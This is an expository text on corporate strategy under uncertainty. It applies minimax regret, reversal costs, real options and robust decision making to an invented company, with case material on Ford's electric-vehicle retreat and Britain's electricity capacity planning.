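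Managers who distrust numerical probabilities can sometimes rank scenarios by likelihood instead. Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners who start from a few core scenarios, as Britain's National Grid does with its energy forecasts, could state only that each extreme variant is less likely than the core scenario it came from. If the invented company's board agrees only that the new technology is at least as likely to win as to lose, p lies between 0.5 and 1. The largest expected regret is then 70 for Stay, 35 for Hedge and 20 for Turn, and the board can choose Turn without naming a probability. If the board agrees only that the technology is at most as likely to win as to lose, the largest expected regret is 40 for Turn, 35 for Stay and 33.5 for Hedge. The gap between Stay and Hedge is too small to settle much, and Stay would have the lower figure if the directors could agree that p is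 no higher than 0.47.

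## Counting the cost of reversal, and deciding whether to wait

The regrets in the table are for a company that keeps its first direction for all five years. If the managers stay with the old technology and the new one wins, their regret is the full 70. But they would probably notice within a year or two and try to change course. How much regret that would save depends on what the change costs and how long it takes.

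### One-way and two-way doors

In his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Jeff Bezos divided decisions by whether a company can reverse them. The Los Angeles Times, in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), quoted his description of Type 1 decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", like one-way doors. In the longer extract in NOBL's *How Jeff Bezos Frames Decisions for Speed and Inventiveness*, he says companies should make these decisions slowly, after wide consultation. He thought most decisions are Type 2, or two-way doors, which a company can go back through if it dislikes the result. He worried that large organisations use one slow process for everything, which makes them less inventive.

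Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, wrote in a later Amazon letter that a company can undo a wrong two-way decision with few or no consequences. By that standard, replacing a main technology is never a two-way decision. It is seldom strictly one-way either, since companies do abandon technologies after building factories for them, at great expense and over several years. Sorting decisions into two types helps managers decide how long to deliberate, but to calculate regret they need to know how much a reversal would cost and how many years it would take.

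A company can also make an irreversible choice by keeping its current direction, although the image of a door suggests that it loses nothing by staying where it is. IESE Insight's *Sunk costs and competitive advantage in the era of digital business* describes how Nokia, once dominant in mobile phones, did not invest early enough in smartphones and had effectively locked itself out of the market by the time the need for change was clear.

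### What makes a direction hard to leave

In *Commitment* (1991), the business scholar Pankaj Ghemawat gives four causes of strategies persisting. A company is *locked in* when it has invested so much in a strategy that it keeps to it, and *locked out* when it has passed up an opportunity that will not return. *Lags* matter because a strategy takes time to produce results, so managers have to stick with it for a while to benefit. *Inertia* is slowness that comes from within the organisation.

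The economist F. M. Scherer, reviewing Ghemawat's book, explained that Ghemawat put commitment at the centre of strategy because a commitment endures, so it can make one company perform differently from another for years. The chapter summary that the bookseller Booktopia prints calls commitment the only general explanation for sustained differences in performance. Managers can calculate the cost of reversal without accepting that sweeping claim, but they do need the summary's more modest point that the harder a choice is to reverse, the further ahead they have to look before making it.

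To quantify a reversal, managers have to measure three things separately. *Sunk cost* is money that no later decision can recover, such as the price of a machine that nobody else would buy. *Exit cost* is what the company must still pay to leave, including cancellation fees, severance pay and settlements with partners. The *lag* is the time between deciding to change and having most of the business running in the new direction.

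A company considering a factory should count the money it could not recover if the factory proved a mistake. Once it has built the factory, that money is a sunk cost, and the company should ignore it in later decisions.

### The regret of a mistake the company can reverse

Let G be the regret in the table for a given state, which is the gap between the best payoff available and the payoff of the company's direction. Let H be the horizon in years, t the years until the managers know they chose wrongly, L the years the change then takes, and K the money cost of changing. If the gap builds up evenly over the horizon, the company loses G/H in each year it spends in the wrong direction. It spends t + L years there and then also pays K, so its total loss is G(t + L)/H + K.

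The managers do not have to reverse, however. If reversing would cost more than keeping the wrong direction until the horizon, they can keep it and lose G. The regret is therefore:

the smaller of G and K + G(t + L)/H

Managers can easily count some costs twice when they estimate K. Suppose a plant costs 20 and has no resale value. The payoffs in the table already include that 20, and spreading the gap evenly over five years charges 4 of it to each year. A company that abandons the plant after two years has already counted 8, so K should include only the remaining 12 plus the exit costs.

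The two full directions, Stay and Turn, give the clearest comparison. Leaving out Hedge does not change their regrets, because Hedge is not the best direction in either state. Both cases below have a five-year horizon, and the managers learn of their mistake after one year.

| Case | Stay, if the new technology wins (G = 70) | Turn, if the old one holds (G = 40) | Smaller regret |
|---|---|---|---|
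| A change takes 3 years and costs 10 in either direction | 10 + 70 × 4/5 = 66 | 10 + 40 × 4/5 = 42, so the company carries on and its regret is 40 | Turn |
| A late move to the new technology takes 1 year and costs 5; the move back is as before | 5 + 70 × 2/5 = 33 | 40, as before | Stay |

In the first case, being able to reverse lowers Stay's regret only from 70 to 66, because the change would not be complete until the fourth year. In the second case, Stay's regret falls by more than half, and the company can reasonably keep the old technology and see what happens. Such a short lag is plausible if equipment makers sell the new technology ready to install. Going back to the old technology could take much longer, because the company would have to reopen closed plants and rehire people who had found other jobs.

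The lag matters more here than the cost of changing direction. Each extra year in the wrong direction adds 14 to Stay's regret, whether the company spends it noticing the mistake or correcting it. If K is 5, Stay has a lower regret than Turn only when noticing and correcting the mistake take less than two and a half years in total. If the managers in the second case needed two years to recognise their mistake instead of one, Stay's regret would be 47 and they should turn at once. Even if changing direction cost nothing, Stay would have the lower regret only if the total were less than about 2.9 years.

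If moving late is cheap, managers also need to be more confident that the new technology will win before they act. When neither choice could be reversed, Stay and Turn did equally well on average if the new technology had a 0.36 probability of winning. This break-even probability rises to 0.38 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. A company that can follow quickly does not need to move until the new technology is more likely than not to win.

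The assumption that value builds up evenly is often wrong. A new technology usually earns little at first, so a company may lose little by missing the first two years. If the gap of 70 built up as 5, 10, 15, 20 and 20 over the five years, Stay's regret would be 60 in the first case and 20 in the second. The formula also assumes that a company that changes late then does as well as if it had changed at the start. A company that has to win customers back from established competitors will do worse.

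Hedge would still have the smallest maximum regret in both cases, at 35 and 32. Boards that rejected it because no probability makes it the best direction on average can do so again. The figure of 33 for Stay also depends on managers changing course when they should. If they defend their original choice instead, as Staw's students did, the regret is 70.

### What Ford's retreat from electric vehicles cost

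Ford's reversal on electric vehicles shows how large these quantities can be. In July 2022 Ford and the Korean battery maker SK On formed a joint venture, BlueOval SK, to build battery plants in Tennessee and Kentucky. On 15 December 2025 Ford announced that it had stopped making the current electric version of its F-150 pickup and would cancel three planned electric vehicles. It expected charges of about $19.5 billion. Denning (2025), in *Will Ford’s Massive EV Charge Be Another Dead End?*, noted that this exceeded the operating income Ford had reported for the previous three years.

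A charge of this kind mostly writes down assets the company has already paid for. Ford (2025) expected to pay only about $5.5 billion of the total (28%) in cash, mostly in 2026 and the rest in 2027. The remaining $14 billion was largely sunk before anyone decided to reverse, so it reflects the cost of the original choice more than the cost of leaving it.

The news site Electrek reported what Ford recorded in the last quarter of 2025, and Ford (2026) gave the figures for the next six months in its report for the quarter to June. In billions of dollars, the main parts are:

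| Part | October to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled electric models and assets now worth less | 10.7 | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Leaving the battery venture | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Total | 13.9 | 4.2 | 18.1 |

Ford expects up to $2 billion more in costs from the cancelled models, which could bring the total to about $20 billion, close to its first estimate.

A charge classed as non-cash can still lead to large cash payments later. In *4 Things to Know About Ford's Second-Quarter Results*, Sherry House (2026), Ford's finance chief, wrote that over $3 billion of the $3.6 billion charge from closing the venture was non-cash. Most of the charge arose because Ford took over two Kentucky plants and other assets worth $0.9 billion, together with a $3.8 billion US Department of Energy loan for building one of the plants. Ford now pays 4.814% interest on the loan, about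 $183 million a year, and has to repay the principal between 2030 and 2040.

In Ford's favour, the venture had paid it $3.1 billion after drawing on the loan, and Ford no longer guarantees half of the venture's borrowing. In effect, Ford received much of the money up front and will repay it later. A company estimating K should include any debts it would take on, even if its accounts show little cash going out in the year it leaves.

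The Kentucky plants also show how little a specialised factory may be worth in its next-best use. The two plants and the other assets were together worth less than a quarter of the loan for one plant. Ford is converting the Kentucky site to make batteries that store electricity for power grids and data centres, and plans to invest about $2 billion in that business over two years. Without such a use, the assets might have been worth even less.

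Ford's lag depends on how different the new work is from the old. It expected the first storage batteries within 18 months of the announcement. The Tennessee site, where it had planned to build electric trucks, will make petrol trucks from 2029. In Ohio, a petrol and hybrid van will replace the cancelled electric van the same year. The lag for the trucks and vans is at least three years, about the same as in the invented company's first case.

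Nearly three and a half years passed between the start of the battery venture and the decision to retreat. With the lag added, t + L is over six years. On a five-year horizon starting in July 2022, the formula would therefore give no benefit from reversing, although Ford had good reason to expect its losses to continue after July 2027. The formula is for making the first choice, so a company that later considers reversing should set a new horizon starting then.

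Calculating Ford's regret would also require an estimate of what Ford would have earned by the same date without the investment, so none of these charges is itself the regret. The electric division's ordinary losses, $4.8 billion in 2025 according to Fortune (2026), are a cost of the direction on top of the special charges.

### Policy, rivals and what has happened since

General Motors also retreated. The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *Schlechtes E-Auto-Geschäft*, reported that GM took a $6 billion charge for cutting production of electric cars and batteries, and a separate $1.1 billion charge for restructuring its business in China. Ford's charge was more than three times GM's electric charge, but companies differ in what they include in such charges, so the ratio is a poor measure of which company made the bigger mistake.

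Both companies faced a change that neither controlled when the US government ended a $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars. Ford listed regulatory changes among its reasons for dropping its larger electric models. Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA), Ford (F), and GM (GM) Face a Weaker EV Market* describes a Reuters investigation of September 2026, which found that government policy, chiefly the end of the credit, had derailed many American plans for electric cars. *GM's Q3 sales drop 5.5% as its electric models collapse* (Popa, 2026) reports that sales of GM's electric Equinox fell 92.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that fall probably reflects a rush to buy before the credit ended. In Europe, where governments kept their rules requiring carmakers to sell cleaner cars, electric cars made up 29% of registrations.

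A company that sells in both places should therefore split "the new technology stalls" into more than one column, since the same technology can do well under one government and badly under another. If the next government can withdraw a subsidy, its withdrawal should be a separate state, particularly if the plan is profitable only with the subsidy.

Ford also blamed weak demand and high costs, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that electric cars priced between $30,000 and $35,000 were still selling well without subsidies. Carmakers had rushed to build electric trucks and SUVs costing around $75,000, which customers found interesting but too expensive. Ford's mistake may partly have been building the wrong electric vehicles, and its plans suggest that it thinks so. It is keeping its platform for smaller, cheaper electric models, and by 2030 it expects hybrids and electric vehicles of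 all kinds to make up about half of its sales, up from 17% in 2025.

Ford's results since then have been mixed. Its electric division delivered 28,000 vehicles to dealers in the second quarter of 2026, down from 60,000 a year earlier, and its loss narrowed from $1.3 billion to $0.9 billion. Some of that improvement came from selling fewer loss-making vehicles, and some from a one-off adjustment to a supply agreement. David Whiston's *Ford Earnings* (Morningstar, 2026) reported that the third-quarter loss was $352 million (25%) smaller than a year earlier. Ford raised the low end of its 2026 profit forecast to $10.5 billion.

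The new electric platform is due in late 2027, and Ford does not expect the division to make a profit until 2029. The division still spent $2 billion on plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier, although some of this was for storage batteries. It will take several more years to find out whether the retreat was wise.

### What a company gains by waiting

When a choice is hard to reverse, a company may do better to put it off. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats the chance to invest as a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A company that invests today gives up that option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing.

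Their best-known example is a factory that costs 1,600, can open at once and has no resale value. It would earn 200 this year, then either 300 or 100 a year for ever, with equal chance. At a 10% interest rate, an income of 200 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 2,000 today.

The factory earns an average of 200 a year, starting this year, so its earnings are worth 200 + 2,000 = 2,200. Investing now is worth 2,200 − 1,600 = 600. The usual test is whether an investment is worth more than it costs, and by that test the company should build.

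Suppose the company waits a year. If the earnings are 300, the factory is then worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300. Building it gains 1,700, which is worth 1,545 today. If the earnings are 100, the factory is worth only 1,100 and the company does not build. Waiting is worth half of 1,545, or 773. The company does better by waiting, even though building now would be profitable on average.

The advantage of 173 is the sum of three effects. By waiting, the company loses this year's earnings of 200, saves 145 by spending the 1,600 a year later, and gains 227 by avoiding an even chance of owning a factory worth less than it cost. The size of the good outcome does not affect this advantage, because the company owns a factory in that case either way. If the factory might earn 500 instead of 300, the values of investing now and of waiting would rise by the same amount.

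Comparing regrets also favours waiting. If the company builds now and earnings fall to 100, it loses 400 that it could have avoided. If it waits and earnings rise to 300, it ends up with 55 less than if it had built at once. The largest regret is therefore 400 for building now and 55 for waiting. The average regrets are 200 and 27, again a difference of 173.

If the company could sell the factory for 1,480 after a year, before collecting that year's earnings, building now would be worth 773, the same as waiting. Waiting is therefore better only if the company would lose more than 120 by selling. For a battery plant like the ones in Kentucky, the loss would be far greater.

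### When waiting costs more than it saves

In the factory example, waiting costs only one year's earnings. Nobody else builds a factory in the meantime, the company learns everything it needs by watching, and it can open the factory as soon as it decides to. Choices between technologies seldom meet all these conditions.

Rivals can remove the advantage of waiting quite easily. Suppose a competitor builds first and keeps some of the customers, so that a late factory earns less than 300 a year in the good case. If it earns less than about 265, a drop of 12%, waiting is worth less than 600 and the company should build now. The invented company's second case is also sensitive to small losses. Stay's regret was 33, assuming the company catches up completely after two years. If the company lost a sixth of the remaining advantage to competitors, Stay's regret would rise to 40, the same as for turning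 at once, and if it lost half, the regret would be 54. Nokia's late move into smartphones suggests that losses of that size are possible.

Some knowledge also comes only from doing the work. A company can learn the price of a product by watching the market, but not how many faulty units its own workers would make in the first year. If the main uncertainty is of this kind, waiting will not reduce it. Practice also lowers production costs, so a competitor that starts first may grow larger and produce at lower cost.

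Lead times also make waiting less useful. In Dixit and Pindyck's example, the company sees next year's earnings and opens its factory the same year. If the factory takes three years to build, the market may change again before it opens, making the news the company waited for out of date. In the first case, Stay also means waiting one year before a three-year change, and its regret was 66.

In *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, his Amazon letter for 2016, Bezos suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. He meant ordinary decisions more than one-way doors, where he favoured slow deliberation. But if the new technology is winning, each year of deliberation costs the invented company 14. The managers can compare that with the value of another year's evidence. If they expect to choose the same direction whatever the evidence shows, they have no reason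 to wait for it.

Waiting therefore makes most sense when the uncertainty will soon settle without the company's help, the investment has little resale value and late entrants do nearly as well as early ones. A pending court ruling on a subsidy fits this description well, but a race to sign up customers who will rarely change supplier does not, because late entrants would struggle to win them.

### Paying for a shorter lag

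A company can invest in stages instead of committing fully or doing nothing. It pays for a small first stage that gives it the right to continue. A pilot plant or a separate unit for the new technology usually loses money, and boards tend to close it because they judge it by its own results. It makes more sense to judge it by whether the extra time to decide is worth the money.

In the first case, where a change takes three years and costs 10, Stay's regret is 66. Suppose a pilot would cut the lag to one year and the cost of a later change to 5, as in the second case. The regret would then be 33 plus the pilot's cost if the new technology wins, and the pilot's cost alone if the old one holds. A company choosing between Stay and Turn by minimax regret should therefore stay and run the pilot if it costs less than 7, because the largest regret is then below Turn's 40. If Hedge, at 35, is also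 an option, the pilot must cost less than 2.

The pilot looks much better when judged by expected regret. If it costs 5, its expected regret is 33p + 5, where p is the probability that the new technology wins. That is lower than for Stay without a pilot when p is above 0.15, and lower than for Turn when p is below 0.48. Hedge never had the lowest expected regret, but the pilot can, because it costs much less and prepares the company for a second decision.

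These figures hold only if the pilot shortens the process, and many pilots do not. A trial that shows whether customers like the product shortens t, the time until the managers know they are wrong. It does not shorten L if the company would still need three years to obtain permits, build a plant and train its staff. To shorten L, the pilot has to deal with whatever takes longest, which might mean buying a site and obtaining the permits without building, or signing a supply agreement that the company can expand later. The managers can ask each department what it would be waiting for in the first year of a full change, and start on that.

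A separate unit with its own budget and engineers can shorten the lag because the company would be expanding something that already works, and because the unit does not have to win money from the old division every year. But like the joint venture that Hannan and Freeman's theory would favour, it meets little resistance because it leaves the old business alone. If most of the lag lies in closing old plants and retraining their workers, a separate unit will barely reduce it. Converting one old production line would be a better test, since the company could measure how long its own people take to change and use that in place of its guess for L.

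A company that turns to the new technology can also stage its investment, keeping one old plant open and a small team of engineers employed so that going back would take one year instead of three. If the old technology holds and K is still 10, this would cut Turn's regret from 40 to 10 + 40 × 2/5 = 26. Keeping the plant and team is worth considering if it costs less than 14 over the period and the company can afford it while also paying for the move.

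## Checking which directions and scenarios decide the answer

The managers of the invented company decide which directions and states go into the regret table. Under minimax regret, adding or removing one can change the choice, even if the company rejects an added direction or nobody thinks an added state is likely. Before acting on the answer, the managers should find out which directions and states it depends on.

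### A rejected proposal that changes the choice

Suppose someone in the old division proposes a fourth direction, borrowing heavily to buy rivals in the old industry. The company would control the market and earn 110 if the old technology holds, but would own unwanted factories and earn 0 if the new technology wins.

| Direction | Payoff if new wins | Payoff if old holds | Regret if new wins | Regret if old holds | Largest regret | Largest regret before the proposal |
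|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 30 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Turn | 100 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Hedge | 65 | 28 | 35 | 82 | 82 | 35 |
| Buy rivals | 0 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |

Buying rivals has the largest regret of the four directions, so the company rejects it. But including it in the comparison raises the best payoff from 60 to 110 in the state where the old technology holds, which adds 50 to the regret of every other direction in that state. Stay's largest regret comes from the other state and remains 70, while the largest regrets of Turn and Hedge rise well above 70. Minimax regret now selects Stay instead of Hedge, although the managers have not changed their estimate of what either would earn.

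A rule satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* if adding a direction or changing its payoffs never affects how the rule ranks the others. Maximin and expected payoff satisfy it because they score each direction from its own payoffs alone. Minimax regret violates it, and the statistician Herman Chernoff raised this as a serious objection in 1954.

The new choice, Stay, also never has the highest expected payoff when all four directions are on the list, whatever the managers believe about the two technologies. Let p again be the probability that the new technology wins. Turn has a higher expected payoff than Stay when p is above 0.36, and buying rivals has a higher one than Stay when p is below 0.63, so at least one of them is better than Stay at every value of p.

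### Adding a proposal on purpose

Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision is the single best in some scenario, adding a suitable proposal can make it the minimax-regret choice. The proposal has to look far better than everything else in that scenario and very bad in the others. It then raises every rival's regret in that scenario, while its losses in the others keep it from being chosen.

A manager who wants the company to stay could get that result by adding a proposal that earns nothing if the new technology wins and between 98 and 160 if the old one holds. Below 98, the company would still choose Hedge, and above 160, it would choose the proposal itself. The engineers who want to turn could reply with a crash programme that earns 120 if the new technology wins and nothing otherwise. If only the programme is added to the original three directions, the largest regrets are 40 for Turn,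 55 for Hedge, 60 for the programme and 90 for Stay, so the company would choose Turn. If both camps submit their proposals, the company would choose Hedge again, with a largest regret of 82.

The company never carries out a rejected proposal, so nobody finds out whether its promised payoff was realistic. A manager who exaggerates the payoff therefore takes little risk. Managers should check the best payoffs of proposals they expect to reject as carefully as those of their favourites.

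This can happen without anyone intending it. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can build any combination of three projects, and the cost of each project does not depend on the others. When all three are available, the planner builds only the second, and its largest regret is 2. When the third is not available, the planner builds the first and second, and its largest regret is 1. The firm behind the first project therefore loses its contract because the third project is available, even though the planner doesn't build the third either.

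### The conditions behind the rule

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, extend Milnor's work comparing rules according to the conditions each one satisfies. They show that maximin and minimax regret share most of these conditions. Under both rules, renaming the states or listing one twice does not change the ranking, and a direction that has a higher payoff in every state ranks higher.

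The rules differ in how they treat new directions. Suppose a board accepts the shared conditions and full independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose it also accepts that the ranking should not change when there is a chance of some outside event fixing the company's payoff at the same level in every state. Puppe and Schlag show that the board must then use maximin, which ignores how much the company would miss by choosing Stay if the new technology won.

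Minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of independence, in which adding a new direction does not change the ranking of the others as long as it is not the single best in any state. Under a stronger condition on outside events, where the fixed payoff may differ between states, minimax regret is the only rule left. Both results require that the payoffs possible in different states overlap, so they could fail if, for example, every payoff in a recession were below every payoff in a boom.

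The managers can use the weaker version as a test, because a proposal can change the ranking of the other directions only if it raises the best payoff in at least one column. If the payoff from buying rivals had been 60 or less when the old technology holds, adding that proposal would not have changed the ranking of the other directions.

In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye published a set of eight axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. As Anderson and Zachary summarise them, two concern new directions. One is the weaker version of independence just described. The other requires full independence only when there is no uncertainty, meaning that no direction's payoff depends on the state.

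Anderson and Zachary also consider every rule that combines a decision's regrets into one score, as long as the score changes smoothly and never falls when a regret rises. They show that if such a rule satisfies full independence with three or more decisions, it gives the same choices as minimising average cost under some set of probabilities. Under any other rule of this kind, a proposal that nobody accepts can change the choice.

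### Whether regret should depend on what was available

Defenders of regret can reply that this is what regret means. If the company could have bought its rivals for a good price and the old technology then held, it did miss 110, and its shareholders would say so. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, researchers at the RAND Corporation, made this case for regret in 2003. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) quotes their view that it helps decision makers choose strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives".

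Mogensen and Thorstad are not persuaded. They compare the problem to an election in which a candidate with no chance of winning changes who does win, and they think avoiding this matters much more than not looking foolish. They also point out that the list of alternatives is partly arbitrary, because anyone can divide one policy into many versions.

The reply is convincing when managers will have to answer for the gap. A chief executive will face questions if a competitor buys up the industry and prospers, and may reasonably want to limit them. The reply is less convincing for a company that cares about money, because the price of its rivals does not affect what Stay or Hedge would earn. It also depends on the company being able to make the purchases. If competition authorities would block them or no bank would lend the money, the company could never have earned 110, and the row does not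 belong in the table.

### How two scenarios can fix the answer

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Zachary proved that two scenarios are enough to determine the minimax-regret answer when a planner is choosing a single quantity and every scenario's cost curve is convex. A convex curve bends upwards, so costs rise faster the further the planner moves from the best amount.

If the invented company could split its business cleanly, it would only have to choose the share x to move to the new technology. Its regret would be 70 × (1 − x) if the new technology wins and 40x if the old one holds. As before, the best share is 64%, where both regrets are about 25.5.

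Adding ten more scenarios, such as one in which both technologies survive, would not change the answer unless at least one of them had a regret above 25.5 at 64%. But if the managers estimated that a full move would pay 150 rather than 100 when the new technology wins, the regret in that scenario would become 120 × (1 − x) and the best share would rise to 75%. The answer depends entirely on the two scenarios that most strongly favour opposite choices, and planners often know least about those.

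Anderson and Zachary show that n + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the answer when there are n quantities to choose. If a company is choosing both the share to move and the amount to borrow, at most three scenarios would therefore determine its answer. The result does not cover a set of separate yes-or-no decisions. In their example with three projects and five scenarios, dropping any one scenario changes which projects the planner builds.

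For a plain list of directions, each direction's largest regret comes from one scenario. A table with three directions and twenty scenarios can therefore be cut to at most three scenarios without changing any direction's largest regret. Scenarios that managers add to make their analysis look thorough may have no effect on the result.

### How Great Britain decides its electricity capacity

Great Britain has used the rule for more than a decade to decide how much generating capacity to secure for future winters. In 2015 the system operator, National Grid, had to recommend an amount for the winter of 2019–20, weighing the risk of power cuts against the money wasted on excess capacity. It valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and put the cost of each megawatt of capacity at £49,000 a year. An extra megawatt therefore paid for itself if, without it, supply would fall short for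 more than about 2.9 hours a year, which is close to the official reliability standard of three hours.

National Grid considered 19 scenarios, five main ones and 14 variants. Zachary calculated that minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts (GW), and that only two of the variants determined this figure. One combined slow progress towards green energy with low demand, and the other assumed a cold winter. The other 17 scenarios, including all five main ones, could have changed a good deal without affecting the result. National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it considered only 19 possible amounts, each just enough to meet the reliability standard in one scenario.

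In this case the rule did little harm. Giving the five main scenarios equal probabilities would have led to 47.7 GW, and doing the same for all 19 would have led to 48.0 GW. Zachary explains that this was because the regret curves had nearly the same shape and the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced. A company can't rely on this if its scenarios include an extreme outlier.

Anderson and Zachary report that National Grid used this analysis in 2017 to examine its choice of scenarios much more thoroughly. In 2021 the independent experts who review the operator's work were still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

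Planners were still using the rule in 2026. The operator, now a public body called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), recommended 41.4 GW of capacity for the winter of 2030–31. The same kind of expert panel reviewed NESO's latest recommendations in the *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), published by the British energy ministry, DESNZ. In July the energy minister accepted the 41.4 GW figure (Shanks (2026), in *Security of Electricity Supply*) and planned to buy 40.9 GW in an auction in March 2027 and the other 0.5 GW in a later auction.

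For 2027–28, NESO recommended buying 5.0 GW, which was the rule's answer plus a 0.4 GW "risk premium". The panel explains that NESO now handles much of the uncertainty with simulations based on probabilities, which leaves fewer separate scenarios for the regret calculation. With fewer scenarios, the rule gave less capacity than planners were used to, so NESO added the premium to match the reliability of earlier years. The panel supported the premium but called it ad hoc, and asked for a more formal approach as NESO moves towards using probabilities throughout.

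DESNZ's panel also considers the incentives of whoever draws up the list. A blackout would damage NESO's reputation, but NESO does not pay for buying too much, so the panel assumes that it will lean towards caution. The panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position. In a company, managers who would be blamed for one kind of failure may likewise think of more scenarios in which it happens.

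The operator has also used the rule to choose which transmission lines to build, and has looked for a method to replace it there. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, a study for NESO on which Zachary also worked, found that the rule's results often depend on the exact scenarios in ways that are hard to foresee. Of the four methods they scored against NESO's needs, minimax regret came second to robust Bayesian analysis, in which planners give each scenario a probability, calculate average costs, and then vary the probabilities to see which decision stays best or close to best. Another reason NESO gave for the study is that it plans to use a single pathway for the nearer term, and the rule is of little use without several scenarios.

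### Two repairs to the rule

Anderson and Zachary suggest two ways to make minimax regret less fragile.

Regret can be measured against the median payoff in each state instead of the best, since a single proposal with a very high payoff has little effect on the median. With the invented company's original three directions, Hedge's largest shortfall from the median is 0, the smallest of the three. When buying rivals is added as a fourth direction, Hedge's largest shortfall rises to 16 but is still the smallest, compared with 17.5 for Stay and 24 for Turn.

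The median is harder to manipulate, but several similar proposals can still move it. If the old division submitted two versions of its plan to buy rivals, with the same payoffs, the median would fall to 30 when the new technology wins and rise to 60 when the old one holds. These are Stay's payoffs, so the company would stay. Duplicating a proposal does not affect ordinary minimax regret, because the copy does not change the best payoff in any state.

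The other fix, for extreme scenarios, uses the likelihood ranking described earlier. Planners state only that each extreme scenario is no more likely than the ordinary one it came from, then apply minimax expected regret.

Suppose the managers add a state in which the new technology wins and the government also bans the old one. Stay would earn 0, Turn 110 and Hedge 68, so the regrets would be 110, 0 and 42. Hedge's largest regret rises from 35 to 42, and the choice moves to Turn, whose largest regret is 40. If the managers agree that the new technology is no more likely to win with a ban than without one, the worst case for Hedge is an even chance of each, which gives an average regret of 38.5. Turn's worst case is still 40, so the company goes back to Hedge. The managers can reach this choice without estimating the probability of a ban.

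### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Planners can also use scenarios to find a plan's weak points rather than to choose the best plan. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for this purpose around 2000. Traditional scenario planners usually work with two or three stories about the future, whereas in robust decision making a computer generates hundreds or thousands of futures by varying the uncertain numbers in a model.

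Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared three climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert modelled many different people deciding how to use energy, and gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range. They used a search procedure to pick 1,611 combinations of values that represented the full range of possibilities. They then identified the five quantities that mattered most to the choice, varied them, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting future.

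The result was that adding subsidies to the tax could work better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology became more productive with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Finally, analysts search futures they have not yet tried for cases that contradict the advice. Any they find can help them design a better policy, and they then repeat the analysis.

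Lempert and colleagues usually recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. In their standard definition, a plan does well enough if its regret is small, and the decision-makers have to say what counts as small.

This approach partly solves the problem of extreme scenarios, because a plan's score depends on how many futures it does well in and not only on its worst one. However, Mogensen and Thorstad argue that counting futures equally is hard to distinguish from treating them as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. A manager could make Turn look more robust by generating more futures in which the new technology succeeds.

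Measuring success by regret also lets a rejected proposal again change which directions pass. If the managers accept any regret up to 40, Turn and Hedge pass in both states when only the original three directions are considered. After someone proposes buying rivals, no direction passes in both. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold that does not depend on the other plans. If the company's lenders would close it at any payoff below 25, Stay and Hedge pass in both states, Turn and buying rivals each fail in one, and new proposals cannot change these results.

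Mogensen and Thorstad also note that the method is too new to have a track record, since the decisions it has informed will take decades to play out. They warn that if any good-enough plan is acceptable, a company might choose one that another plan beats in every future. They suggest treating the threshold as a minimum requirement and using other criteria to choose among the plans that meet it. The managers could choose between Stay and Hedge by average payoff, which favours Hedge only if p is above 0.48.

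A company can do a small version of this in a spreadsheet. For each direction that passes, the managers ask what would push it below 25. Hedge earns 28 if the old technology holds, after a deduction of 12 for higher unit costs, so it would fail if those costs exceeded 15. Stay earns 30 if the new technology wins, and would fail if the old product lost customers slightly faster than expected. The managers can therefore check the estimates of Hedge's unit costs and Stay's customer losses first.

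### Checks to make before deciding

The simplest check is to remove each direction in turn and recalculate the regrets. For the original three directions, the largest regrets are:

| Change to the list | Stay | Turn | Hedge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40 | 35 | Hedge |
| Remove Stay | – | 8 | 35 | Turn |
| Remove Turn | 35 | – | 32 | Hedge |
| Remove Hedge | 70 | 40 | – | Turn |

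The row without Hedge only identifies the runner-up, since Hedge was the original choice. The row without Stay is more important. Hedge wins the original table only because Stay is on the list, even though the company rejects Stay. Stay sets the best payoff in the state where the old technology holds, and without it Turn's regret there falls from 40 to 8. The same would happen if the company lost the ability to stay, for instance by selling its old plants.

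When a rejected direction affects the choice, the managers should first ask whether the company could and would take that direction. They should then compare the remaining directions directly. Since Hedge beats Turn on average only when p is below 0.19, a board that thinks the new technology has at least one chance in five has little reason to choose Hedge over Turn, whatever Stay would have earned.

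The managers should also check whether the choice changes when they remove each state that sets some direction's largest regret. With only two states, this check is uninformative because removing either one always leaves the direction that suits the other. This is a good reason to add a few states between the extremes. The check is informative with the ban on the list, because removing the ban returns the choice from Turn to Hedge. The managers therefore have to decide whether a ban within five years is credible enough to settle the company's direction.

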